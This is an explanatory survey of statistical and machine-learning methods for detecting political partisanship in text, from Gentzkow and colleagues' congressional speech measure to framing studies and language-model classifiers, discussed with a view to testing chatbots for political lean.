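Take a vocabulary of two phrases. Republicans use phrase A 80% of the time and phrase B 20% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. After hearing A, the observer gives a probability of 0.8 to the speaker being a Republican, and after hearing B, 0.2. If the speaker is in fact a Republican, the observer's expected belief in the right party is

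0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The sum is the same for a Democrat, so partisanship is 0.68. But an observer who names the more likely party will be right 80% of the time, the highest accuracy possible when the total variation distance is 0.6.

Partisanship is lower than accuracy here because it takes the observer's doubt into account. In general, the best possible accuracy is at least the partisanship, π, and at most ½ + ½√(2π − 1). Readers who treat partisanship as detection accuracy will therefore tend to underestimate what a good classifier could do.

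### Why raw counts exaggerate partisanship

Gentzkow and colleagues applied the measure to speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. After removing procedural and rare phrases, they had 508,352 distinct two-word phrases, which 7,732 speakers used 287 million times. The true R(j) and D(j) are unknown, and with this many phrases, putting the observed frequencies into the formula gives a badly wrong estimate.

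Suppose the two parties speak equally often and in exactly the same way, so that true partisanship is 0.5. A phrase that occurs only once still has to come from one party or the other, and the formula will treat it as a perfect giveaway. If a phrase occurs twice, both uses come from the same party half the time. For a phrase that occurs n times, the estimate averages ½ + 1/(2n):

| Uses of each phrase | Estimated partisanship when the truth is 0.50 |
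|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.505 |

In the congressional data, each phrase appears about eight times on average per two-year session. With so few uses, chance alone could make one phrase look more revealing of party than a full minute of speech was in 1874, when the corrected estimate for a minute was 0.54. Dropping rare phrases reduces this finite-sample bias, but Gentzkow and colleagues found that it was still substantial after they excluded 99% of the phrases.

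Gentzkow and colleagues exposed the bias with a permutation check, in which they assigned parties to speakers at random and reran the calculation. Random labels mean nothing, so the true value is 0.5 in every session and anything above that is bias. The uncorrected estimates from the shuffled data were far above 0.5. They also rose and fell over the decades almost in step with the estimates from the real data, so most of the apparent change in partisanship came from changes in how much speech there was to count. Taken at face value, the uncorrected estimates from the real data would show that Congress was much more partisan in the past than it is now. Gentzkow and colleagues found the same fault when they shuffled the data for an earlier index by Jensen and colleagues (2012), which had suggested that polarisation was as high in some earlier periods as today.

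Their first remedy is a leave-out estimator. For each speaker, it takes the phrase frequencies from that speaker's own words but the beliefs ρ(j) from everyone else's:

π = ½ × (average over Republicans of Σ own frequency of j × others' ρ(j)) + ½ × (average over Democrats of Σ own frequency of j × [1 − others' ρ(j)])

In the earlier example, two speakers each use a phrase once, and the estimator guesses each speaker's party from the other's. If the parties do not differ in word choice, the two speakers share a party half the time, so the right and wrong guesses average out to 0.5. The estimator leaves out any phrase that only one speaker used, because no one else's speech can indicate which party favors it.

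The leave-out estimator is easy to compute, but it cannot separate party from other things that affect speech. If Southern members use regional expressions and mostly belong to one party, those expressions will look partisan. The researchers' preferred method, a penalised estimator, gives each phrase a score for each speaker:

score(j) = baseline popularity + effects of the speaker's characteristics + φ(j) if the speaker is a Republican

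The probability of choosing a phrase is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all phrases. The characteristics include state, region, gender, chamber, and whether the speaker's party holds the majority. Fitting the model includes a penalty proportional to the size of φ(j), so φ(j) is exactly zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A phrase that one Republican used twice will usually end up with no party effect.

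On shuffled data, both corrected estimators stay close to 0.5. The researchers also learned the beliefs from four-fifths of the speakers and tested them on the rest. The corrected estimates were consistent with this test, while the uncorrected ones had greatly overstated how well anyone could predict party. Simulations suggest that the leave-out estimator is still slightly too high and the penalised one slightly too low.

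### Partisan speech in Congress since 1873

Gentzkow and colleagues extended their measure from one phrase to a one-minute speech in Congress, which contains about 33 phrases after processing. They describe the results as the probability of guessing the speaker's party correctly, but strictly, the figures are expected beliefs. The last column of this table uses the relation above to add the range in which the accuracy of the best guess must lie.

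| Session | Expected belief in the true party | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1873–75 | 54% | 54–64% |
| 1989–90 | 57% | 57–69% |
| 2007–09 | 73% | 73–84% |

The gap between the parties' language hardly grew for more than a century, then widened sharply within two decades. The figures apply to an observer who knows the true model, in which each phrase a speaker chooses is independent of the others. Speakers repeat themselves, so a minute of real speech probably contains somewhat less evidence than 33 independent choices would.

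The turning point coincides with the 1994 election, when the Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House with a platform whose wording they had tested on focus groups. Gentzkow and colleagues think such innovation in persuasion was probably the immediate cause, but say they cannot settle the matter. The increase is concentrated in a small share of phrases. A chatbot that avoided the few thousand most partisan phrases would presumably lose much of this signal, but weaker differences would remain across the rest of the vocabulary.

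The researchers also separated what the parties talk about from how they talk about it, by sorting phrases into 22 topics by hand. Between-topic partisanship is what the observer would learn from the topic alone, such as the choice of taxes over the environment. Within-topic partisanship is what the observer would learn from the wording within a given topic, such as "tax relief" rather than "tax breaks". Wording within topics accounts for most of the rise, with the largest increases in immigration, crime and religion. The choice of topic reveals much less about the speaker's party. This matters for chatbots because the user usually chooses the topic, which leaves the wording to the model.

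The measure mainly detects party. Across members of Congress, the Republican lean of a person's speech correlates at 0.537 with a standard measure of how conservatively that person votes. Among members of the same party, the correlation falls to about 0.13. A tool trained this way might recognise a chatbot that sounds like a Democrat but would be poor at telling a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

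### Classifier accuracy as the measure

Peterson and Spirling (2018) measured partisanship more directly in the British House of Commons. They trained several machine-learning algorithms to predict a speaker's party and used the accuracy of the predictions as the measure. Higher accuracy in one year than in another means that the parties were further apart. This method needs no model of how people choose phrases, and it is the closest precedent for testing a chatbot with a classifier.

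Gentzkow and colleagues object that the measure shows significant partisanship even in made-up data where speech has no connection with party. Their evidence comes from Peterson and Spirling's own permutation tests. The amount of this false partisanship also changes over time, which is a particular problem for a study of trends.

Two common mistakes can produce such a result, though they may not explain this one. The first is to assume that the chance level is 50% when the classes are unbalanced. It is higher, and it changes whenever an election changes the balance. The second is to include speeches by the same person in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then recognise a member from a constituency's name and predict the party it learned for that member, even if the researcher assigned each member's party at random.

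A defender of the accuracy measure can reply that both faults can be fixed. The tester can balance the classes, keep all of one speaker's text on the same side of the train-test split, and compare the real accuracy with the accuracy on shuffled labels instead of with 50%. The objection still shows that a raw accuracy above 50% does not prove there is a political signal. The same precautions apply to chatbots, with prompts in place of speakers, because a classifier trained on other answers to the same question may recognise the question rather than the politics.

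### A replication without party labels

*Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rise in partisanship that Gentzkow and colleagues had found. Its method uses the text of Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 and is not given the speakers' parties.

An earlier version of the work by three of the four researchers gives the details. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, analysed 614,613 speeches by 355 senators, with a vocabulary of 12,527 two-word phrases. Their model extends the idea behind Wordfish. It treats each speech as a mixture of 25 topics and gives each senator a position x. The expected count of a phrase is the sum, over all topics, of

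(amount of the topic in the speech) × (neutral rate of the phrase in the topic) × exp(x × η)

where η is how strongly the phrase's use in that topic depends on the speaker's position. A senator at x = 0 uses every phrase at its neutral rate. Party enters only at the end, when the researchers compare the average position of Republicans with that of Democrats.

The gap between the parties was negligible before the 1990s, grew quickly from the start of that decade, peaked around 2010 and then narrowed slightly. The algorithm had no party labels to fit, so chance associations between phrases and labels cannot have produced this pattern. The formula also has a separate term for how much each topic is discussed, so the senators' positions reflect how they talk about a topic more than which topics they choose.

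The gap between the parties' speech correlated at 0.77 with the gap in their roll-call votes. Gentzkow and colleagues had found that speech and votes changed very differently over 140 years, but both gaps grew after 1990. The replication uses only the Senate speeches from the same collection, so it confirms that the trend does not depend on one statistical method, but it is not evidence about speech outside Congress.

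### What the methods need before they can score a model's text

To apply any of these methods to a chatbot, a tester has to use them on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020) trained the penalised estimator on congressional speeches and used it to score 15.1 million articles from 718 local newspapers. They kept only the 14,224 phrases that occur in both collections and checked which phrases most affected the newspaper scores. They also trained a separate model for each period, so that articles from 2005–2008, for example, were compared with speeches from the same years.

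Text that a model wrote in 2026 needs to be compared with reference texts from about the same time, because the party associated with a phrase can change. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that "American people" was among the most Democratic phrases in Congress in 2007–08 and among the most Republican in 2015–16. "Tax relief" and "minimum wage" have also shifted from one party to the other.

Even with these precautions, a single text is hard to classify. The model that Widmer and colleagues trained labels 71% of Republican speeches as right-wing, but also 42% of Democratic ones. With equal numbers from each party, its accuracy is about 65%, even on the speeches it was trained on. Like the classifier that Amayuelas and colleagues used, it is better suited to averages, and Widmer and colleagues average its results over a newspaper's articles.

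Scores of exactly zero need separate treatment because a text can score zero when it contains none of the phrases the model associates with a party, as well as when left-wing and right-wing phrases cancel out. Less than 1% of the congressional speeches scored zero, against 17% of the cable news transcripts to which Widmer and colleagues also applied their model. Leaving out the zeros raised the share of right-wing transcripts from 48% to 58% for Fox News and from 34% to 40% for MSNBC. If many of a chatbot's answers contain no scored phrases, the average will look neutral because the model's vocabulary doesn't fit the text. A tester should report how many answers scored zero and check that known partisan writing in the same format doesn't score zero.

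The tester also has to control for the prompt by using the same questions for both sides' reference texts, much as Gentzkow and colleagues control for region. The tester should base the margin of error on the number of separate prompts, not the number of phrases, because a chatbot repeats stock expressions across its answers.

All of these methods count words or short phrases and ignore how a sentence uses them, a limitation that better data would not fix. The sentence "The court found no evidence of voter suppression" raises the count of "voter suppression" as much as an accusation would. A chatbot that fairly reports both parties' arguments in their own words will therefore use partisan phrases from each side, and its score will depend on which side it quotes more.

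## Recovering party from topic selection and framing

A text without partisan phrases can still show which side its author is on. In 2022, President Biden called for new gun laws after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Washington Post and the New York Post both reported his remark that people couldn't buy a cannon when the country adopted the Second Amendment. The Washington Post added that a survivor had asked Biden to make schools safer and send more police, while the New York Post added that fact-checkers had repeatedly declared the cannon claim false.

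*All Things Considered* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such additions partisan events, which an outlet reports selectively because they help its side or hurt the other. A list of party phrases would probably miss both, and "more police" might even count towards the right.

The researchers tested how much the choice of events reveals by reducing news articles to the events in them, each recorded as an actor, an action and an object. They then trained a program to predict from these events whether an article came from the left or the right. With one article at a time, the program scored about 64 on macro F1, a measure on which random guessing gets about 50. When it could compare articles from different outlets on the same story, it scored about 88. On 50 later articles about the Uvalde shooting and the end of *Roe v. Wade*, it did no better than guessing when given one article at a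 time, but scored about 84 when it could compare them.

The design of the test may explain some of this gain. The 50 articles came in pairs, one from each side, so a program given both only had to decide which was further left. But removing the partisan events lowered its scores more than removing the same number of random events, so the choice of events did carry information about an article's side.

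Comparison helps because an omission isn't visible in the text alone. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares a story with reports of the same event from outlets with other leanings, and looks for minor statements that the story stresses and important ones that it leaves out.

The events that reveal which side an article favours can be hard to identify, even when the side is clear. Two trained students agreed closely on which side each of the 50 articles favoured (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on which events were partisan (0.43). The best program scored 34 at finding those events, compared with 29 for random selection. A developer could therefore learn that a chatbot's answers lean left without learning which sentences to change. Adding a fact from the other side may not help much either. *Crossing the Aisle* (2023)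 examines how outlets use "counter-partisan" events, which favour the side they oppose, to appear objective while promoting a position.

### Frames and how researchers code them

Political scientists study this kind of selection as framing. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which framing something means selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent. The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it.

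The framing of a news story can affect whom audiences blame for a problem, even if the story is accurate and names no one to blame. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) describes research by Shanto Iyengar on news about poverty. After stories about individual unemployed people, audiences were more likely to blame poverty on personal failings. After stories about national unemployment rates, they were more likely to blame the government or other forces outside a person's control.

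*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of framing. Equivalency framing puts the same information in different words, such as "quitting smoking will increase your lifespan" and "continuing to smoke will decrease your lifespan". Emphasis framing selects different information, such as the danger to the smoker or the danger to the smoker's family. Checking each statement for accuracy won't catch either type.

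Card and colleagues used 15 general categories to compare frames across issues. These include economic effects, morality, fairness and equality, legality, crime and punishment, security, cultural identity, and a catch-all "other". In newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, student coders marked the passages that suggested each frame and chose one primary frame for each article. In the later stages, almost every article had at least two coders, who received feedback on how well they agreed. In the last stage, pairs who had chosen different primary frames met to discuss their choices.

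Coders still disagreed often. Two of them read a 2006 Denver Post editorial on immigration and agreed on which passages used an economic frame. But one labelled the opening, about critics of illegal immigration who want stricter policies, as policy prescription, and the other as public opinion. Agreement on the exact passages averaged only 0.08 to 0.23 across issues and stages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is strict, since agreement falls when coders start or end a passage at different words. Card and colleagues also regard some of the disagreement as useful evidence that readers interpret the same text differently.

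A frame label does not identify a political side. The Denver Post editorial mentions that immigrants add workers and taxpayers and also increase the number of people using public services. Both points are economic, but the first is more useful to supporters of immigration and the second to opponents. A tester who counted frames in a chatbot's answers would also have to record which side each one favors.

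Programs can code frames, with mixed results. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes a model, trained on the corpus, that picks the right primary frame 67% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53% on 300 Portuguese news articles, and it did especially badly on morality, fairness and quality of life. Kunjar and colleagues tested language models on a new collection of articles about the 2022 US mpox epidemic, because models may have seen older test collections during training. Human coders consistently did better than the large models, and smaller language models sometimes did too. Models released since then may have closed the gap, but a tester would need to check them against human coding first.

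### Splitting partisanship into topic and wording

Researchers can detect party without naming the frames if they separate topic from wording, as Gentzkow and colleagues did for speeches in Congress. In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings in the United States.

To illustrate the split, suppose people tweet about either gun laws or the shooter. Democrats choose gun laws 60% of the time and Republicans 40%. Within each topic, every tweet uses one of two phrases, and Democrats use the first 70% of the time and Republicans 30%.

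- **Between topics:** an observer who learns only the topic gives the true party an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.
- **Within topics:** an observer who hears a phrase, and compares it only with other phrases on the same topic, gives the true party 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

An observer who uses both topic and wording reaches about 0.59. The two contributions don't add up exactly, but wording clearly reveals more about party than topic does here.

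To assign a party to the writers of real tweets, Demszky and colleagues labelled users who followed more Democratic than Republican politicians as Democrats, and those who followed more Republicans as Republicans. They could label 51–72% of users this way, depending on the event. They checked the labels by comparing the share of users labelled Republican in each state with the state's vote, and found a close match.

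They then sorted the tweets into eight topics. A program turned each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped tweets with similar numbers. The researchers read the results and gave the topics names such as "laws & policy" and "solidarity". To stop the topics from matching individual shootings, they used only word stems common in tweets about at least three shootings. They also dropped about a fifth of the tweets because these fitted two topics almost equally well.

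They measured between-topic partisanship by replacing each tweet with the name of its topic and applying the leave-out estimator, which corrects for chance differences in small samples. They measured within-topic partisanship by applying the estimator to the words of the tweets on each topic separately, then averaging the results, with more weight given to more common topics.

Overall partisanship ranged from 0.517 to 0.547, compared with about 0.53 in Congress in recent years. When the researchers assigned users to parties at random, the values stayed close to 0.5. These figures describe the evidence in a single word or two-word phrase, so small differences matter. *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2025) notes that in Congress, a value of 0.54 for one phrase corresponds to 0.73 for a minute of speech.

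For most of the shootings, wording within topics indicated a user's party better than the choice of topic did. Wording also became more partisan between 2015 and 2018, while the partisanship of topic choice stayed level. Tweets about the shooter's identity and ideology were the most partisan, at 0.55, followed by laws and policy at 0.54, expressions of solidarity at 0.52 and news reports at 0.51. Topic choice still gave some indication of party, since Republicans were more likely to tweet about the investigation and the shooter, and Democrats about policy and solidarity.

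A fixed list of party phrases would miss some of the within-topic differences. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use "terrorist" in every case where the shooter was white, and Republicans were more likely to use it when the shooter was a person of colour. A classifier that gave the word one weight for all 21 shootings would lose much of this signal, because the two patterns would partly cancel out. The two most common comparisons with past events were to the Sandy Hook school shooting, mainly by Democrats, and to the September 11 attacks, mainly by Republicans. Democrats also used "should", "must" and "have to" more often than Republicans. In a sample of 200 uses of such words, 78% were calls for action.

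How much of the difference counts as topic and how much as wording depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues give the example of immigration on cable news, where CNN and MSNBC might cover overcrowded camps for asylum seekers while Fox News covers crime at the border. This is a difference within a topic if the topic is "immigration", but a difference between topics if "asylum conditions" and "border crime" are counted separately. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore did not try to separate subtopics from wording in their own study. In studies that use a few broad topics, "within-topic" partisanship includes the choice of facts and aspects as well as the choice of words.

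### Eight rhetorical features of television news

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, by Dutta and colleagues, measures how news programmes treat each party. The researchers analysed 408,464 episodes from Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC, broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They cut the transcripts into about 3.5 million segments of roughly 800 words, or five minutes of speech.

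GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored a sample of 86,131 segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and explained each score. A smaller program, trained to reproduce these scores, scored the remaining segments. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from three trained human assistants on 250 segments.

Phrase-based methods did worse on the same segments, though not all did as badly as the regression trained on congressional speeches. A measure based on the method of Gentzkow and colleagues reached 0.819. This suggests that word choice reveals a good deal about television news, and that much of the regression's failure came from its congressional training text. A language model can also recognise criticism or blame in unfamiliar words, which may explain its remaining advantage.

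The researchers read GPT-4o's explanations and found eight features that kept recurring. They then had the model mark each feature as present or absent in every sampled segment, and fitted a linear formula to predict the score. A segment with none of the features gets 50.4, and each feature that is present changes the prediction by a fixed amount:

| Feature of the segment | Change in predicted score |
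|---|---|
| Reinforces Republican viewpoints | +17.1 |
| Reinforces Democratic viewpoints | −10.4 |
| Negative towards Democratic viewpoints | +8.6 |
| Negative towards Republican viewpoints | −8.2 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 |
| Uses inflammatory language | +1.2 |
| Focuses on factual reporting | 0.0 |

A segment that reinforces Democratic viewpoints and blames Republicans for a problem would therefore score about 31. On segments not used to fit it, the formula explained 73% of the variance in scores. A neural network given the full transcript explained 80%, so the eight features capture most of the variance that the network could explain.

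GPT-4o produced both the scores and the feature labels, and the features came from its reasons for the scores, so the 73% partly measures how consistent the model is with itself. To address this, the researchers refit the formula with human labels included, and all six features that involve a party kept their direction. They also repeated the main analyses with four other language models that differ in political lean and got similar results.

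The last two features, inflammatory language and factual reporting, have near-zero figures because either side can use them. Inflammatory language can therefore be common in strongly partisan segments and still, on average, be a poor indicator of which side they favor. For the same reason, a calm, factual tone is no evidence that a chatbot's answer is neutral.

ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to the middle throughout, with median scores between 49.5 and 50.0. This is partly because they covered every topic in a less partisan way than the cable channels did, and partly because they spent about 75% of their airtime on crime and on "other topics", a category that includes weather and sport. These were the least partisan categories on every channel.

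An overall average can hide a lean in this kind of coverage. A network that spent 75% of its time on subjects where it scored 50 and 25% on subjects where it scored 40 would average 47.5 overall. For the same reason, chatbot testers should report results for each topic separately.

### What a chatbot still chooses

A chatbot's user usually picks the topic, so the choice of topic reveals little about the model's political leaning. The model still selects which facts and examples to include, what to put first and how much space to give each point.

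Take the question "How partisan is US cable news?" and two invented answers, both based on figures from Dutta and colleagues. The first might read:

More than 90% of Fox News episodes from 2013 to 2025 leaned clearly conservative, while about 55% of MSNBC episodes and 30% of CNN episodes leaned liberal. After the 2016 election, MSNBC moved 11.8 points left on a 100-point scale, CNN 8.2 points left and Fox News 6.3 points right. After the 2020 election, MSNBC and CNN moved towards the centre, but Fox News did not.

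And the second:

After the 2016 election, MSNBC moved 11.8 points left on a 100-point scale, CNN moved 8.2 points left and Fox News moved 6.3 points right. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, MSNBC moved 5.9 points left and CNN moved 4.1 points left. More than 90% of Fox News episodes from 2013 to 2025 leaned clearly conservative, while about 55% of MSNBC episodes and 30% of CNN episodes leaned liberal.

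Every sentence matches the study, and the two answers share two of their three sentences. But the first answer presents Fox News as the most partisan channel and the one that failed to moderate, while the second presents MSNBC and CNN as the channels that kept moving away from the centre. Readers would probably guess that a liberal wrote the first and a conservative the second. A classifier that counts phrases would find almost no difference between them, and it could not detect the change of order. A reader who saw only one answer also could not tell which fact it left out.

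Testing a chatbot for this kind of selection requires a list of what it could have included. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used a list of 243 arguments on 28 contested topics, most with roughly equal numbers for and against. It put neutral questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" to eight models at several length limits, and another model recorded which arguments each answer made or dismissed. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model made more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, so every model selected among them.

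The researchers measured which arguments the models included, which they kept when limited to as few as 50 words, and how much of the answer each argument took up. On all three measures, every model favoured socially libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones and economically left-wing arguments over right-wing ones, with the near-exception of Grok 4, whose choice of economic arguments was about as balanced as the list itself. The models also tended to put libertarian and left-wing arguments first. On average, 62.5% of answers to questions with a social dimension opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of those with an economic dimension opened with a left-wing one. The lists contain slightly more arguments on those sides, so picking the first argument at random would give about 52% and 53% respectively, which makes the economic lean in openings small.

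These results don't directly indicate party. "Libertarian" is not the same as "left". In the United States, for example, a libertarian argument about gun ownership usually comes from the right. The economic results also rest on only nine topics. The measures are averages over many answers, so they show a consistent tilt but not how often someone could identify a side from one answer.

Some of the framing in an answer also comes from the user. *Framing the Narrative* tested this with pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. Questions that contained a political assumption, such as one that stressed pressure on public services, had a larger average effect. A tester who used only one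 side's terms could mistake the model's response to those terms for its usual lean, so the test should include each question in both sides' wording and in neutral wording.

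## What language-model classifiers detect and where they go wrong

Researchers now build most detectors on language models, which process words in context and can in principle pick up differences that phrase counts miss. These detectors often do well on the kind of text they were trained on but tend to be less accurate on other kinds. Almost none were trained on chatbot answers.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

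To make a fine-tuned classifier, researchers start with a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that has already learned general patterns of English. They add a final layer that outputs a probability for each political label, then train the whole model on thousands of labelled texts. Researchers can instead prompt a large model, the kind that runs a chatbot, to label the text, and they can include a few labelled examples in the prompt.

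Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, fine-tuned classifiers on ten collections of American texts, including news articles, politicians' tweets, party platforms and podcast descriptions. On texts not used in training, their best classifier was right 87% of the time on average, ranging from 58% on a collection of short news texts to 99.8% on the podcast descriptions. It processes only about the first 256 words of a text. This limit barely affected accuracy in their tests, probably because the political leaning of most of the texts is clear early on. But a chatbot answer that starts neutrally and ends with one side's argument could escape detection.

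Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, prompted GPT-4o to label the titles of YouTube videos and news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored 64% on the videos, and 69% and 50% on two collections of articles. Adding twelve labelled examples on similar subjects, four from each class, raised the YouTube score to 69%. Telling the model to reason step by step lowered the YouTube score from 64% to 62%.

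Whole articles are also hard for prompted models. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 news articles, split evenly among three classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48%, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%. More recent models may do better. Fine-tuned models seem to do far better, but much of their advantage may come from recognising where an article was published.

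### Party from conversations about other subjects

A single text may contain too little evidence to infer its author's politics, but people usually write more than one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, measured how much a detector gains from several texts by the same person, including ones not about politics.

Their first collection came from Debate.org, a debating website where 3,511 users had said they were Republicans or Democrats. They had posted 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, such as religion, science and music. The second came from Reddit, where the researchers picked 1,000 users whose comments were well received in a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, left out any from the two forums used for the labels, and combined each user's comments from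 the same forum into one text. To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 comments from the partisan forums. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right 92% of the time.

GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted the party of each text's author and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. On single texts, GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama's was 0.619 and 0.534. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best conventional classifiers, trained on other texts from the same sites, reached about 0.61 on Debate.org and 0.58 on Reddit. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the texts where its confidence was lowest, but scored above 0.8 where its confidence was highest.

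The researchers combined the guesses for each user's texts by simple majority vote, by a vote weighted by confidence, or by majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence. The last method usually worked best. On non-political Reddit texts, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 for users. On non-political Debate.org texts, the score rose only from 0.619 to 0.685. One likely reason is that the Reddit users had about 23 texts each on average, while the Debate.org users had about six. The Debate.org result used only 30% of the users' texts, so a few revealing texts can matter more than many ordinary ones.

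GPT-4o detected ideology in Debate.org users' arguments much better on some subjects than on others. It scored 0.742 on religion, almost as high as the 0.750 it scored on politics. It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health, and did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. It generally did better on subjects closer in meaning to politics, and on those that attracted more of the users who also debated politics.

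To find the most informative words, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained each word. Average confidence was low for words such as "penny", "foods" and "car", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", as well as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats mentioned Taylor Swift and the electric car maker Rivian more often than Republicans did. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so a phrase count would have treated those terms as uninformative. GPT-4o was probably relying on what people wrote around them.

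These users had all shown their party openly, so people who are less politically engaged may be harder to classify. Some texts filed under other subjects also contained politics, such as arguments about abortion in the health category. When the researchers filtered out more of this material, both models still did well. The debates took place in public between 2007 and 2018, so some of them may also have been in the models' training data.

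A chatbot's choice of examples and comparisons may reveal a political leaning even when the subject isn't political. A test that uses only political prompts could therefore miss a signal in its answers about health or religion. But associations between everyday subjects and political parties can also mislead a detector. If a user asks about the range of a Rivian, a detector might classify the answer as left-leaning because Democrats talk about Rivian more than Republicans do.

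### Recognising the source instead of the ideology

In *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles from 73 news outlets. AllSides, a website that rates media bias, had labelled each article as left, centre or right. Only 3% of the labels differed from the outlet's overall rating, so a classifier could score well just by recognising the outlet.

To test this, the researchers trained BERT in two ways and tested each version on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. When the training set included other articles from those outlets, BERT was right 79.8% of the time. When it included none, accuracy fell to 36.8%, below the 41.7% BERT would have scored by giving every article the most common label. The researchers had already removed the names of authors and outlets, so BERT was probably relying on house style. In a separate test, it identified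 which of 73 outlets an article came from about 80% of the time.

One of the two remedies tested was adversarial adaptation, which adds a second classifier that predicts the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article. Training rewards BERT for predicting the political label and penalises it for making the outlet easy to identify. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 46.2%.

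The other remedy, triplet training, uses three articles on the same topic. Two share an ideology but come from different outlets, while the third has a different ideology but comes from the same outlet as one of them. Training moves the representations of the two articles that share an ideology closer together and the third further away. This raised accuracy to 51.4%. Adding information about the outlet's Twitter followers raised it to 72%, but that gain isn't evidence that ideology can be detected from the text alone.

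The best text-only result on unfamiliar outlets is thus close to the 48% that Kennedy and colleagues found for a prompted model. In most of Volf and Simko's news collections, each article is labelled with its outlet's rating, and the same outlets can appear in both training and test sets. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they did not check whether their classifiers had learned features of particular outlets, so their 87% may overstate how well the classifiers recognise ideology.

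A prompted model can take this shortcut without training, because it already associates well-known outlets with political sides. On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o was right 88% of the time when Haroon and colleagues gave it only the outlet's name, but 55% of the time when they gave it the headline and text. It labelled a video title about Donald Trump's political future as neutral, then changed the label to liberal when told the video came from CNN. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also judge texts differently when told that a particular language model or a person of a particular nationality wrote them.

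Party names can also influence human coders. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an experiment in which coders were more likely to label a statement positive if it carried the name of Austria's Greens, and negative if it carried the name of the far-right FPÖ. The names of two centrist parties made no difference.

These results are another reason to hide which chatbot wrote an answer, but the test with BERT shows that removing names does not remove style. If most of the left-wing training examples came from one chatbot and most of the right-wing ones from another, a classifier could learn to tell the chatbots apart instead of the ideologies. The tester can check for this by running the classifier on answers from a chatbot that contributed nothing to the training set.

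### Government, opposition and the passage of time

Hirst (2014) describes a classifier that easily separated Liberals from Conservatives in the Canadian Parliament by their vocabulary. It was trained on debates from when the Liberal Jean Chrétien was prime minister, and its answers were systematically wrong on debates under the Conservative Stephen Harper. The classifier had learned to associate defensive and congratulatory language with the Liberals, who were in government during the training debates, and attacks with the Conservatives, who were in opposition.

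The researchers checked this explanation on the European Parliament, which has no government and opposition in the usual sense. They could still separate left from right fairly accurately there, and the distinguishing words concerned policy and values: "unions", "equality" and "gender" on the left, and "subsidiarity", "competitiveness" and "Christian" on the right.

Classifiers trained on US Senate speech appear to have a similar problem. In *Read My Lips*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) trained classifiers on everything each senator said in each two-year session from 1995 to 2014. One type was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to word counts, such as whether a senator used "tax" more than 65 times. The table groups the trees' accuracy by majority party and omits the 2001–2002 session, when control of the Senate changed hands.

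| Majority in the training session | Tested under a Republican majority | Tested under a Democratic majority |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 76–89% | 24–44% |
| Democratic | 23–49% | 52–87% |

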